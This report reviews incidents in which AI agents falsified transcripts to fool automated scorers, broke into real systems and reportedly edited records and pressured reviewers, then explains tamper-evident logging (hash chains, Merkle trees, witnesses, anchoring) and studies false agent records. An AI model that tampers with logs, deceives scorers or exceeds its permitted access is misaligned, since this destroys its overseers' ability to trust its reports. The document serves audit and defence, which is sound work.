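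Agents warned one another not to use the early method on a real flag, because a failed attempt could expose them to the flag in a way the scorer might notice. Around 01:30 UTC on July 12, less than a day after the method had improved, a large share of the agents stopped at the same time. METR thinks an external process probably ended their runs. Many of these agents had probably not submitted an answer yet, so nobody knows whether they would have used falsified transcripts to claim a pass. The small scale of the tests is therefore not evidence of restraint.

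### Whom the agents meant to deceive

Whenever METR saw an agent explain why it wanted to alter its transcript, the agent was trying to fool the automated scorer. One wrote of finding a way to "make scorer believe" that it had used the intended weakness. OpenAI likewise found little evidence of attempts to thwart human reviewers.

The agents spent days trying to deceive a transcript scorer whose existence they had inferred from a research paper, but OpenAI had not set one up. METR's understanding is that an agent could have passed by submitting the flag it had derived. The agents acted on what they believed about oversight, so a developer cannot assume that agents will leave a record alone just because no automated system reads it.

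The agents wrote openly in their reasoning about cheating and made no known attempt to disguise that reasoning, although anyone who investigated the run could read it. This supports the view that they were not thinking about people, since an agent that wanted to fool a human investigator would have had good reason to hide those passages first. METR isn't sure why the agents left their reasoning undisguised. Training may have taught them not to worry about it, since OpenAI tries to avoid rewarding or penalising what models write there. In that case, the openness would be a habit and would not show that the agents were willing to be honest with people.

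The agents also made a few attempts to mislead people outside OpenAI. One agent submitted malicious code to a private Hugging Face repository and described it as temporary network diagnostics. Another chose a stolen account partly because it looked more established, which would make a request for access to a dataset more likely to succeed. METR considers these the strongest examples it found, but still relatively weak. By contrast, the agents often reasoned about how to get past automated security checks at both companies.

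None of the agents told a human what was happening, though a search of all the transcripts found between three and six that considered raising an alarm. One of these noted that it had no user to notify. The agents worked for days without a person questioning them or checking their work, so they had few occasions to lie to a human. It is unknown how they would have behaved if a human had questioned them, and the agreed scope of METR's investigation did not cover whether they would have done worse things in other circumstances.

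Deceiving a scorer can still mislead the people who rely on the score. If no model can honestly solve 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, an honest result cannot exceed 78%, but an agent that could make any cheated flag look legitimate could score 100%. OpenAI uses such results to judge how dangerous a model is and which safeguards it needs. The effect would be the same as relabelling failures as passes in the 200-task test, whether or not the agent had considered the managers who would read the result.

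The motive likely came from training, where OpenAI's review found that an agent had been rewarded for cheating. The agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but it found a way to reach the original and copied it. Cheating of this general kind became more common across the training runs behind the incident. If training taught the models to satisfy whatever decides their reward, they might also falsify records for a human grader. The July transcripts are compatible with this explanation but do not test it, because the grader the agents had in mind was always a program.

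### Limits of the July findings

The count of 96 is a minimum. METR found several cases that its automated search had missed, including a test by the agent that started the main message board. An earlier search for deception had missed the falsified tool calls entirely. GPT-5.6 Sol, which did the searching, was also one of the models involved in the incident. It made errors and sometimes adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. METR saw no sign that it lied, but could not rule out the possibility.

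The 7% figure applies only to agents that had found the message board. OpenAI chose most of the transcripts it gave the investigators by searching for contact with the board. The 96 would be well under 1% of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched, but nobody has reported searching the other transcripts for the same behaviour. Neither percentage is an estimate of how often agents in general tamper with their records.

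A more serious problem is that successful falsification might leave no evidence. METR argues that the obvious tests it saw are far less sophisticated than tampering that erases all evidence of itself. If agents had progressed from one to the other, some transcripts should show attempts of middling quality, and METR found none. It also saw no messages in which agents announced such a success, though it did not search for them thoroughly. This argument is reasonable for agents that shared their discoveries so freely, but it would be weaker for a single capable agent that worked alone and told nobody.

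Most transcripts are also missing a small part of the agent's activity, often because its container had been reset. Agents aimed to trigger such resets to erase recent entries, but METR found no sign that they succeeded by July 13, when the period under investigation ended. By July 19, agents had broken further into OpenAI's own systems. METR did not have transcripts from those six days, when agents may have gained new ways to reach logs.

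Finally, the agents worked under unusual conditions, with impossible tasks, very large budgets and a way to recruit one another. OpenAI later found that the rate at which a model tries to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's instructions and harness. That is encouraging for ordinary use, but the measurement did not cover tampering with transcripts.

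### Four intrusions without concealment

Anthropic's models also broke into real systems during tests, but Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence, evade oversight or coordinate with other agents. Its assessment, published in September 2026, covers four incidents involving four Claude models and seven runs. Each model had to find a flag in a simulated network and had been told that it had no internet access. A configuration error had left the internet open, and the models attacked real organisations. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed. It then used login details leaked by one of those systems to enter a security company's database.

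These cases show that an agent can cause serious harm and still leave an accurate record of its actions. They are weaker evidence about what agents do when they have something to hide. The instructions in these cases did not say which systems were off limits, whereas ExploitGym's instructions warned that an agent would fail if it used any weakness except the specified one. A Claude model that thought it was still doing the exercise had little reason to hide how it reached the flag.

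Anthropic's search also has limits. Its first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed the set containing the fourth incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. It found no other case as severe. Because the search looked for internet access, it provides little evidence about whether agents altered records in runs without internet access. Anthropic had not yet studied the fourth incident as closely as the other three. It has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of all four.

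The Mythos 5 transcript is misleading in another way, although no one altered it. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, and in July Anthropic took these statements largely at face value. It now thinks the model's reasoning was biased. Other copies of Mythos 5 that saw each tool output separately judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system, but during the incident the model clearly recognised such signs in about 1% of its actions. One of Anthropic's newer misconduct monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after a run, would have missed the incident because that reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated.

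There is also slight evidence that the model changed its account depending on who would read it. Anthropic paused copies of the run and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions could affect real systems. The model acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers, and in 27% when told that its answer was a private note that the operators would not read. Anthropic does not consider the effect large, and these answers are not part of the original record because the question was inserted afterwards. But the difference is a reason not to treat a model's answers to investigators as independent confirmation of its transcript.

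### A reported case of edited records

The most direct sign of deception aimed at people comes from another evaluation, a cybersecurity test run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* describes agents that took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during the test. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, AISI counted 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs and traced 17 to Claude Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol.

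One agent reportedly pressured human reviewers to run malicious code. When people questioned its actions, it changed earlier records and considered continuing under another identity, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests*, which cites CNN. If this account is right, the agent altered records in response to human scrutiny. METR did not see this in the Hugging Face transcripts.

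The detail about the records is second-hand, and its importance depends on what the agent changed. If it edited its own public posts, it would have been trying to deceive their readers, but the institute's transcript of the run would be intact. Changing that transcript would be far more serious and go beyond anything METR found in July. Anthropic left this incident out of its September assessment and said it planned to examine the transcripts separately, so its finding of no concealment does not cover the case in which reporters described concealment most clearly.

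## How tamper-evident logs work

A tamper-evident log reveals changes to its entries but does not prevent them. Software alone cannot make a log tamper-proof. Schneier and Kelsey pointed out in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (1998) that no cryptographic method can stop an attacker who controls a machine from deleting its log. Preventing deletion takes hardware that can write but not erase, such as a write-once disc drive or a printer. Cliff Stoll, who tracked an intruder through a laboratory's computers in the 1980s, attached a printer to a networked computer for this reason.

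### Who may be dishonest, and from when

The designer of a tamper-evident log has to decide whom to distrust. Schneier and Kelsey assume that the machine keeping the log is honest until an attacker takes it over, and their scheme protects the entries written before then. In the 200-task test, the attacker might be an agent that waits until after task 120 to break into the machine holding the verdicts. The scheme should protect the first 120 verdicts but cannot guarantee that later ones are genuine.

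*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) assumes that whoever keeps the log may be dishonest from the beginning. In its design, clients produce events, a logger stores them, and auditors check the logger. Clients have to be honest only while they hand over an event, but at least one auditor has to be honest throughout. These assumptions suit a lab that owns the machine and the keys and has an incentive to report a higher pass rate. But if the harness both produces and stores the entries, an auditor has to trust it when it writes them, because the log can't show whether an entry was false to begin with.

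### The hash chain

The simplest tamper-evident log is a hash chain. The digest stored with each entry covers the entry itself and the digest before it. If eᵢ is entry number i and H is a hash function, then

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

where ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end, and h₀ is a fixed starting value such as a row of zeros. The last digest therefore depends on every entry in the log.

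The table shows the first five verdicts of the 200-task test, with invented four-character digests. Someone has changed the verdict on task 3 from fail to pass but has not updated the stored digests.

| Entry | Original verdict | Stored digest | Verdict after the edit | Digest the auditor computes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pass | 7c1e | pass | 7c1e |
| 2 | fail | b20d | fail | b20d |
| 3 | fail | 4f96 | pass | e83a |
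| 4 | pass | 91c7 | pass | 05bd |
| 5 | pass | d35a | pass | 6a72 |

The auditor starts from h₀, recomputes each digest and finds that entries 3, 4 and 5 no longer match. If the forger replaces the stored digest of entry 3 with e83a, entry 4 still fails to match, because the harness computed its digest, 91c7, from entry 3's old digest, 4f96.

A forger who can write to the whole file can replace all three digests so that everything matches. The hash function uses no secret, so the forger can recompute every digest, and a computer can rebuild a chain of a million short entries in seconds. Removing entries from the end is even easier. If the forger deletes entries 4 and 5, the first three still form a valid chain.

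*Agent Flight Recorder* shows that the end of a hash chain is exposed to tampering. The researchers edited and deleted entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events. With only a hash chain, their verifier caught nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions. It missed the edit and the deletion of the last event because no later entry depended on it. The 90% detection rate reflects the choice of test positions, and testing every position would have given 99.99%. More importantly, the simulated attacker evidently did not recompute the later digests. An attacker who did would have passed every check that a chain alone allows.

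Both weaknesses disappear if someone else holds a copy of the latest digest, d35a. A rebuilt chain ends in 6a72 instead, and a shortened chain doesn't contain d35a. The more elaborate designs either keep such a copy where the forger can't change it or stop the forger from producing a convincing replacement.

### Keys that change with every entry

Forward integrity means that an attacker who takes over a machine cannot alter entries from before the takeover without detection. The cryptographers Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee defined the property formally. Schneier and Kelsey's log achieves it with message authentication codes, which are short tags that only someone with a secret key can compute. It works as follows:

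1. The logging machine and a trusted server share a secret starting key, A₁.
2. For entry j, the machine computes the chain digest hⱼ and tags it using the key Aⱼ.
3. The machine hashes Aⱼ to get the next key, Aⱼ₊₁, and permanently erases Aⱼ.

An attacker who takes over after entry 120 gets only the key A₁₂₁. Hash functions can't be reversed, so the attacker cannot recover A₁₂₀ or any earlier key, and cannot compute a valid tag for an altered entry 50. The server still has A₁, so it can derive every later key and check every tag. Each tag covers a chain digest, so one valid tag authenticates all the entries before it.

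The attacker can still delete entries 101 to 120 but cannot forge replacements. Schneier and Kelsey make truncation detectable by ending each log with a closing entry, after which the machine erases its last key. The server should treat a missing closing entry as a sign of possible tampering, but it cannot determine how many entries are missing, and a crash would also leave the log without a closing entry.

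The attacker also holds A₁₂₁ and can go on adding valid entries. Schneier and Kelsey call this the main limitation of their scheme, and note that an attacker might log a fake break-in hours after the real one. The remedy is for the machine to contact the server more often. They leave the frequency to the system's designer, and say that if attackers are likely to take over the machine once a minute, it should send its entries once or twice a minute. With a fast, reliable and permanent connection, the machine could send each entry to the server immediately and would not need the scheme.

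To check these tags, the server needs a secret that would also let it forge them, so an outside auditor has to trust whoever runs the server.

### Signatures and outside time-stamps

Digital signatures remove the need for a shared secret, because an auditor can check them with only the public key. If a lab signs the latest digest of its log every hour and one signed digest contradicts an earlier one, the two signatures prove that the lab misbehaved.

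The proof works only for someone who has both signatures. A lab that holds the private key can rewrite its verdicts, sign the new chain and withhold the old one. Its signature then proves that the new version came from the lab, but not that there was no earlier version or that the lab signed on the date it gives.

In *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, Haber and Stornetta (1991) use an outside service to date documents. A client sends the service a digest, which keeps the document private, and the service returns a signed certificate with the date and time. The service could still collude with a client to falsify the date. To prevent this, the service numbers its certificates and includes in each one data from the previous request and a hash of the previous certificate's linking data. It also tells each client who made the next request.

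Because this chain links requests from unrelated clients, a dishonest service cannot date a certificate in the future without data from requests it has not yet received. It also cannot backdate one, because other clients already hold the certificates that should contain the new document's digest. A challenger who suspects fraud can ask the next client for a certificate, then the one after that. According to Haber and Stornetta, the service could then cheat only by preparing a false chain long enough to exhaust the most suspicious challenger.

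They also proposed a version without a central service. The document's digest seeds a random-number generator that picks the k users who must sign it. A forger has to keep altering the document until the generator picks only accomplices. If half of all users are corrupt and k is 80, this takes about 2⁸⁰ attempts, or roughly a million billion billion.

Publishing a chain's latest hash makes a long false chain much harder to pass off as real. The company Surety has used the linking scheme since 1995 and printed its latest hash in the *New York Times*, according to Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020). To rewrite the chain convincingly, Surety would have to replace the newspapers in libraries and homes.

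A lab could send such a service the latest digest of its verdicts every hour. If someone changed a Tuesday verdict on Thursday, the rebuilt chain would not match Tuesday's certificate. The certificate proves that the digest existed by Tuesday, but the recorded events could be older. Haber and Stornetta therefore recommend treating a time-stamp only as evidence against backdating. It would stop a manager from passing off Thursday's approval as Tuesday's, but the manager could still hold back an approval made on Tuesday and have it time-stamped on Thursday.

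### Merkle trees

A hash chain is slow to check. To prove that an entry belongs to it, the operator has to supply every link between that entry and a digest the auditor trusts. Crosby and Wallach calculate that for a randomly chosen event in a log of 80 million events, this proof would require an average of 40 million hashes, or 800 megabytes.

A Merkle tree combines the hashes of a log's records in pairs. Suppose a log has four records with the hashes a, b, c and d. The operator hashes a and b together to get ab, hashes c and d together to get cd, and then hashes ab and cd together to get a single value called the root, which changes if any record changes.

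An inclusion proof shows that a record is in the tree. For record 2, the operator supplies a and cd. The reader hashes record 2 to get b, combines a with b to get ab, combines ab with cd, and compares the result with the root. The reader doesn't need to see the other records.

Doubling the log adds only one hash to the proof. For the log of 200 verdicts, a proof contains up to 8 hashes, or 256 bytes at 32 bytes each. For a log of a million entries, it contains about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

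A consistency proof shows that a newer tree contains everything in an older one, in the same order, with new records only at the end. Suppose an auditor saved the root of a three-record log, which was the hash of ab and c. After the fourth record arrives, the operator supplies ab, c and d. The auditor hashes ab with c, which should give the old root. The auditor then hashes c with d, and ab with the result, which should give the new root. If both roots match, the first three records cannot have changed, because both calculations use the same ab and c.

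Transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* warns that a hash tree reveals tampering only if someone other than the operator has kept the old root. Otherwise, the operator can alter a record and recalculate the whole tree undetected, as with a hash chain.

### The history tree

Crosby and Wallach's history tree is a Merkle tree built for a log that keeps growing. Once a branch is full, its hash never changes, so the operator can reconstruct the root of any earlier version by leaving out the later entries, and can prove that any two versions agree. On their log of 80 million events, a proof for a randomly chosen event averaged 3,100 bytes. That is more than the minimum set of hashes would take, partly because the proof also contains a path to the newest entry and data for searching the log.

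A history tree lets auditors divide the work, whereas a hash chain eventually requires every auditor to receive every event. A customer can check just the entries that concern it, because the hashes above the skipped entries would change if those entries were altered.

A tamper-evident log still needs some auditing. If an operator knows that nobody will ever check a particular root, it can tamper with the entries under that root, and Crosby and Wallach say that such a log is no longer tamper-evident. Random checks will probably catch an operator that tampers often. If auditors check 5% of roots at random, an operator that tampers under 100 different roots has about a 0.6% chance of escaping every check.

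Crosby and Wallach also extended the tree so that auditors can detect omissions from search results. Each entry can carry a flag, and a branch carries the flag if any entry below it does. In the 200-task test, the harness could flag every failure. When an auditor asked for the failures, the operator would have to return all 80, along with hashes proving that the omitted branches contained no flagged entries. The proof depends on the harness setting the flags correctly, so it would not reveal a failure that the scorer had recorded as a pass.

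The same method allows an operator to delete old entries and prove that it deleted nothing it had promised to keep. This is useful where privacy rules limit how long a company may store its logs. In a trial on four million events, Crosby and Wallach kept only the events from one computer, which allowed them to remove 98.08% of the events and 95.1% of the tree. They had to keep the remaining hashes to account for the deleted parts.

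### Equivocation

An operator equivocates when it shows different histories to different readers. The lab could keep two logs, one with 120 passes for its safety team and one with 140 for a customer. Each log would have a valid root, signatures and proofs, so neither reader could detect the deception alone. *Agent Flight Recorder* tested forked logs, and neither a hash chain nor a Merkle tree exposed any of them, because each branch was internally consistent.

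The readers can detect it by comparing roots. If two signed roots for the same number of entries differ, the operator has equivocated. If the logs have different lengths, a reader can ask for a consistency proof, which the operator cannot produce. The fork is permanent because no later entry can reconcile the two histories. IETF's *Key Transparency Architecture* (2026), a draft design for logs of the keys that protect private messages, describes forks as "easily detectable" for this reason, but readers can detect them only if they have some way to compare what they saw.

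Schneier and Kelsey suggested that logging machines check one another by exchanging the current digests of their hash chains, with each machine writing the other's digest into its own log. If a machine later rewrites its history, its log will no longer match the digests recorded by all the machines it contacted. The harnesses in a multi-agent system could do the same, but this would add little if one lab controlled all of them.

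### Certificate Transparency

The best-known defence against a dishonest log operator comes from the web. A browser trusts a website because a certificate authority has signed a certificate for it. In July 2011 an intruder obtained a valid certificate for google.com from the Dutch authority DigiNotar, and its use against people in Iran may have gone unnoticed for weeks. Certificate Transparency, which Google proposed, puts certificates into public Merkle-tree logs where website owners can look for certificates they did not request.

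*Secure Logging Schemes and Certificate Transparency* (Dowling, Günther and colleagues, 2016) explains how Certificate Transparency divides the work among log operators, monitors and auditors. The log operator accepts a certificate and returns a signed promise to include it within a fixed time. Monitors download every entry and look for suspicious certificates. Auditors request inclusion and consistency proofs. All of them exchange the roots they have seen, which is called gossip, so that an operator cannot show different logs to different parties without risking detection. Failure to provide a promised inclusion proof is itself evidence of misconduct by the operator, according to the IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021).

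Dowling and colleagues proved that a dishonest operator cannot match one root to two different sets of entries, or give a valid consistency proof for a log that has lost entries, unless it can find two inputs with the same hash. They also proved that a dishonest monitor cannot frame an honest operator for leaving out a promised entry if nobody can forge signatures. The proofs do not cover failures to act, such as when a monitor sees a false certificate and does not report it.

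The system has helped people catch mistakes quickly. Google employees found two unrequested certificates from a Symantec subsidiary within three days in September 2015, and Facebook's security team had two improper certificates revoked within hours. The tree made it hard to hide an entry, but a person or program still had to know which certificates should exist to recognise the wrong ones.

### Witnesses

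Gossip requires many readers to exchange data, so newer logs rely on witnesses. A witness is an outside party that keeps the last root it approved. When the operator publishes a new root, the witness checks the consistency proof and adds its signature, called a cosignature. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* explains that a single witness is enough to prove that a log only grows, but that several are needed to guard against equivocation. Under the *tlog cosignature* specification, readers can require a minimum number of cosignatures, called a quorum, before they trust an inclusion proof.

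Suppose a log has 15 witnesses and readers accept a root only with 10 cosignatures. Two contradictory roots would need 20 cosignatures, so at least 5 witnesses would have to sign both, which an honest witness would refuse to do. In general, any two quorums of N out of M witnesses share at least 2N − M members. This protection fails if readers trust separate groups of witnesses, because the operator can then show each group a different log.

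The witnesses also have to be independent. Transparency.dev describes ArmoredWitness, a network of 15 small devices held by trusted custodians. One team, TrustFabric, operates the network and stakes its reputation on it, so the devices do not represent 15 separate organisations.

Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver* gives Google's Go Checksum Database as a working example of such a log. The database records a hash for each version of each software module that Google's proxy has handled. When a programmer downloads a module, the download tool checks the inclusion proof automatically. In Certificate Transparency, web browsers generally accept the operator's signed promise instead. Valsorda also describes how an operator can hide new entries from a monitor by serving an old root, which a valid proof doesn't reveal. The cosignatures carry timestamps, so the monitor can reject a root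 that is too old.

A lab could ask its auditor, a customer and a university to witness its evaluation logs. They would receive hashes instead of transcripts. But someone could still work out a short, predictable entry such as "task 3: fail" by hashing every likely verdict and looking for a match. Valsorda's key server had the same problem with email addresses. For verdicts, it would be enough to add a secret random value to each entry before hashing it.

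Witnesses do not read the entries, so their signatures don't show whether a verdict is correct. Transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* separates checks on the operator's behaviour from checks on whether the entries are safe to rely on, and warns that people often assume a log is verified when they have done only some of these checks.

### Blockchain anchoring

A blockchain is a hash-chained ledger that many computers copy and extend under shared rules, so no single operator can easily rewrite it. A log's operator anchors the log by writing its latest root to the blockchain, which then serves the same purpose as Surety's newspaper notice.

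*Agent Flight Recorder* (September 2026) applies this to AI agents. Its recorder stores each action with eight kinds of information:

- the action the model proposed
- the policy checks and their results
- any human approval
- the command that actually ran
- its effects
- the sources the agent had consulted
- the versions of the software involved
- the agent that delegated the task, if there was one

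By design, the recorder omits the model's written reasoning. It links the records in a hash chain and builds a Merkle tree for every 100 events. It hashes each tree's root with the previous combined root to produce a new one, so a missing batch breaks the sequence. Only the 32-byte combined root and a pointer to the previous one go on the blockchain. The recorder can encrypt the contents of each event with a separate key, so an operator can show an auditor three events out of a thousand without revealing the rest.

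In the tests on 10,000 events, the Merkle tree raised detection of edits and deletions from 90% to 100% by catching deletions at the end of the chain. The ten forked logs went undetected until the researchers added anchoring, which exposed them all. There were no false alarms. These were single runs on artificial data, though, and the result for deleted endings holds only if a copy of the log exists on another machine.

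The system would anchor a new root every 100 events, or every 100 seconds at one event per second. At the prices the researchers assumed, anchoring 100,000 events this way would cost $6,885 on Ethereum and about $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. An attacker who took over the machine could rewrite the events since the last anchor, so more frequent anchoring gives better protection but costs more. Anchoring every ten events would raise the cost on the cheaper network to about $23.

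*Agent Flight Recorder* argues that a blockchain is the only option that does not require the parties to agree in advance on whom to trust. Two companies in a dispute may not have agreed on a time-stamping service or set of witnesses, but both can read a public blockchain. The anchored root also survives if the company that wrote it goes out of business.

That advantage is limited because the parties still have to know which blockchain account belongs to the recorder. Unless a company announced its account beforehand, it could anchor two histories under two accounts and later present the one it preferred. The blockchain also doesn't store the events or the proofs, so the parties need a separate way to preserve and disclose them. If the company loses the events, the anchor proves only that a log once existed. An operator can also delay an anchor, and nobody will notice unless someone is watching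 for it.

The researchers tested no alternative without a blockchain, so the experiment does not show that a blockchain detects forks better than a witness would. Anchoring exposed the forks because an outsider held the original root, and a cosigned or published root should have exposed them too. The researchers write that a transparency log or time-stamping service may be cheaper and simpler for parties that have already agreed on an auditor, and they consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for internal audits. A lab that already works with outside evaluators would therefore gain little from anchoring if it had several independent witnesses. The case for a blockchain is stronger when an agent deals with many companies that have no prior relationship.

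### Costs

Published measurements suggest that tamper-evident logging slows an agent very little. They come from different machines and cover different amounts of work, so they give a rough idea of the slowdown but can't be used to rank the systems.

| System | Work measured | Typical time per event |
|---|---|---|
| Crosby and Wallach's history tree | Adding an event and signing the new root | 0.57 ms (1,750 events per second) |
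| The same, with signing done elsewhere | Adding an event and computing the root | 0.095 ms (10,500 events per second) |
| *Agent Flight Recorder*, full version | Writing, chaining and batching an event | 0.048 ms (median) |
| Aegis | Intercepting, checking and recording a tool call | 8.3 ms (median) |

Crosby and Wallach tested their system on one core of a 2000s desktop computer, and signing took 83% of the processor's time. Signing only one root in 16 would have raised the rate to an estimated 17,000 events per second. Their department's servers produced about ten events per second, so even the slowest version had ample capacity. The bottleneck was fetching old proofs. The system could produce 8,600 proofs per second for recent events in memory, but only 32 per second for events scattered across the disk.

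The share of storage that the hashes take up depends on the size of the entries. The 80 million events were short lines of text that took up 14.0 gigabytes, and the history tree added another 13.6. A transcript entry can hold pages of tool output, in which case the hashes would take up a much smaller share.

The recorder in *Agent Flight Recorder* added about 27 microseconds per event to plain logging. *Agent Flight Recorder* reports an overhead of about 48 microseconds, but that includes the 20 microseconds that plain logging took in the same tests. The full version used 512 bytes per event, compared with 272 for plain logging. Most of the increase came from the more detailed record format, and the hash chain and Merkle tree together added only 36 bytes. About one event in a hundred took around 30 milliseconds because the recorder also had to finish a batch and sign it, which a working system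 could do in the background.

Aegis, a gate that checks an agent's tool calls before they run, took longer because it does more than write log records. Nian and colleagues report a median overhead of 8.3 milliseconds across 1,000 calls, with 1% of calls taking more than 23.1 milliseconds. That overhead includes extracting the text of each call, sending it to the gate, scanning it for risks, applying the policy and writing a signed, hash-chained record. A call to the language model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds, so the gate adds less than 1% to the time for a typical call.

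These figures don't include the work of keeping old roots, running witnesses and investigating discrepancies, which people and organisations have to do for as long as anyone relies on the log.

### A four-level scale of integrity

Nian and colleagues rate how well agents' records are protected on a scale from 0 to 3. Only two of the existing approaches they surveyed offered any cryptographic protection or tamper evidence.

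| Level | Definition | Mechanisms that fit | Who could still cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: none | Changes leave no detectable sign | An ordinary log file | Anyone who can write to the file |
| 1: append-only | Nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no hashes link them | Write-once discs, storage that only accepts additions | Whoever can replace or reconfigure the storage |
| 2: hash-chained | Changing an entry breaks the later links | Hash chains, including those with changing keys | Anyone who can rebuild a plain chain, or the server that holds the starting key |
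| 3: signed | A third party can verify the records without the original system | Signed chains and signed Merkle roots, Aegis, *Agent Flight Recorder* | Whoever holds the private key |

Nian and colleagues place Aegis at Level 3 themselves, and the other placements follow from their definitions. Keys that change make a chain much stronger against an intruder, but the chain stays at Level 2 because an outsider cannot check the tags without the secret.

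The levels rank logs by how their entries are bound together, not where they are stored, so a higher-level log can be easier to falsify. An intruder will find a Level 1 log on a write-once disc harder to falsify than a Level 2 chain in an ordinary file, which anyone with write access can rebuild.

The scale also has no level above signing, so a log that only its owner has seen ranks the same as one with a quorum of independent witnesses. The owner can rewrite and re-sign the first log alone, but would need the help of several witnesses to rewrite the second. An auditor who reads that a system meets Level 3 should still ask who holds the private key and who outside the company has kept the earlier roots.

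## Why an unaltered log can be false and how independent records test it

Outsiders who have kept a log's earlier roots can show that nobody changed it after the harness wrote it, but the log can still be false. Suppose the scorer in the 200-task test returns a fail for task 3 and the harness records a pass. The hash chain then covers "pass". Every later digest matches, the time-stamping service certifies the root and the witnesses sign it, because the entry hasn't changed since the harness wrote it. If the harness skips a verdict, it links the next verdict to the last one it recorded, and the chain shows no gap.

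Dai and colleagues tested this with aider, a coding assistant that runs in a terminal. They added a hash chain to its record, then modified aider to falsify what it wrote there. In 14 runs, it left out the model's reply. In another 14, it added a closing statement the model had never produced, saying that every test now passed. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs.

Their paper takes its title from the courtroom rule that a party's statements about its own conduct do not prove that conduct. They call a record *hearsay* if only its writer supports it, and *evidentiary* if someone who was absent can check it without trusting the writer.

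### Sixteen frameworks with one writer

Dai and colleagues examined sixteen frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, and found that none kept an evidentiary record. Three wrote their own append-only logs, and one of those also computed a checksum over its log. The other thirteen kept no such log.

On a finer scale, which rated the main record of each session, fourteen of the sixteen frameworks either kept no durable session record or rewrote or deleted it in normal operation. An auditor therefore cannot treat a change in such a record as a sign of misconduct.

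Claude Sonnet 5 searched each framework's source code in three separate passes and had to cite a file and line for each verdict. A DeepSeek model repeated the search, also found no evidentiary record, and agreed on fifteen of the sixteen verdicts. Another model reread the code wherever the first had found nothing and named files it might have missed, but new searches of those files found no such record either. People checked only verdicts on other properties. They agreed with the model on 26 of 33, just below the 80% the researchers had required in advance, so the paper draws no conclusions from those. The paper also leaves out products without public source code, such as Claude Code, whose records may be better or worse.

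### SWE-agent's missing tool calls

Records can also lose entries even when nobody tampers with them. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness for coding tasks, accepts one tool call per turn, but GPT-5.5 sometimes sent several in one reply. SWE-agent then rejected the reply and asked for a single call, without saving the reply or the rejection. The finished transcript looks complete, and every entry in it is true.

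In 28 runs of the unmodified program, GPT-5.5 sent 412 tool calls. The saved transcripts lack 37 of them (9%), and 19 of the 28 lack at least one. Of the missing calls, 21 came in replies that contained several calls, and 14 included a "timeout" setting that SWE-agent does not accept. The researchers could not explain the other two.

SWE-agent did not run the calls it rejected, so most of the missing records are of actions the model attempted but did not carry out. These can matter in an investigation. If an agent tried to delete a log in a reply that SWE-agent rejected, the transcript would not show the attempt.

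The size of the gap depends on the model. On the same 14 tasks, each run twice, the same version of SWE-agent produced 4 misleading records with Claude Sonnet 5, 12 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and 15 with GPT-5.5. These counts use a slightly stricter standard than the 19 above. A lab that switched models could start losing log entries without changing its logging software. Across all five harnesses, 33 of 365 unaltered records would mislead a reader, and 31 of those came from SWE-agent.

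### What readers can tell from the record alone

Dai and colleagues tested whether a careful reader would notice when a record is false. They had the five harnesses work on 14 small programming tasks. Eight re-created failures from real software incidents, and six came from SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of bug fixing. Three AI models then read the records of the runs, along with the failing test's output from before each run and the final changes to the code, both of which came from outside the harness.

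With the records, Claude Sonnet 5 named the fault in 91% of runs, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 81% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 74%. None of them named it in more than 17% of runs when they saw only the final code.

The models were much worse at judging their own evidence. They had to quote the passages they relied on, and a mechanical rule classified each quotation by who had written it. A quotation counted as corroborated if it came from anything other than the agent's own words, even tool output recorded by the harness. Sonnet claimed 87% of its quotations were corroborated, but only 69% were by this rule. The corresponding figures were 94% and 48% for DeepSeek, and 96% and 41% for Gemini. Only 16% to 22% of the quotations came from material that the harness had not written, all of it test output and code changes supplied by the researchers. The models could therefore establish what the fault was and how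 the code ended up, but only the harness's records showed what happened in between.

In the test of 115 altered records, the three models and the human panel saw only one copy at a time. The last column of the table can be calculated from the two rates before it.

| Reader | Altered copies flagged | Originals flagged | Flags that would be correct if 1 record in 20 were altered |
|---|---|---|---|
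| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% | 33% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% | 11% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% | 10% |
| Human panel, majority of three | 37% | 10% | 17% |

Gemini caught the most alterations, but only because it flagged so many records overall. If alterations were as rare as the last column assumes, most of the records each reader flagged would be genuine. All of the readers caught invented entries more often than missing ones. Sonnet flagged 66% of the records with an invented entry and 39% of those with a missing one.

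These rates apply to skilled forgery. The researchers repaired their alteration script five times, until Sonnet could no longer reliably pick the altered copy when it saw both versions side by side. A DeepSeek model still picked it 61% of the time, so some traces remained. The human readers were volunteers from the researchers' own institution, and professional investigators might do better.

Sonnet's answers also depended on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked directly whether aider's false records were faithful, Sonnet flagged all 14 that contained the invented test result, probably because those records showed no test output. When they asked only what had happened, Sonnet quoted that result as the agent's report in all 14 cases. Neither wording helped the models detect a missing reply. Sonnet doubted 7 of the 14 records that lacked one and 5 of 13 honest records, while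 DeepSeek doubted more honest records than incomplete ones.

### A ledger outside the harness

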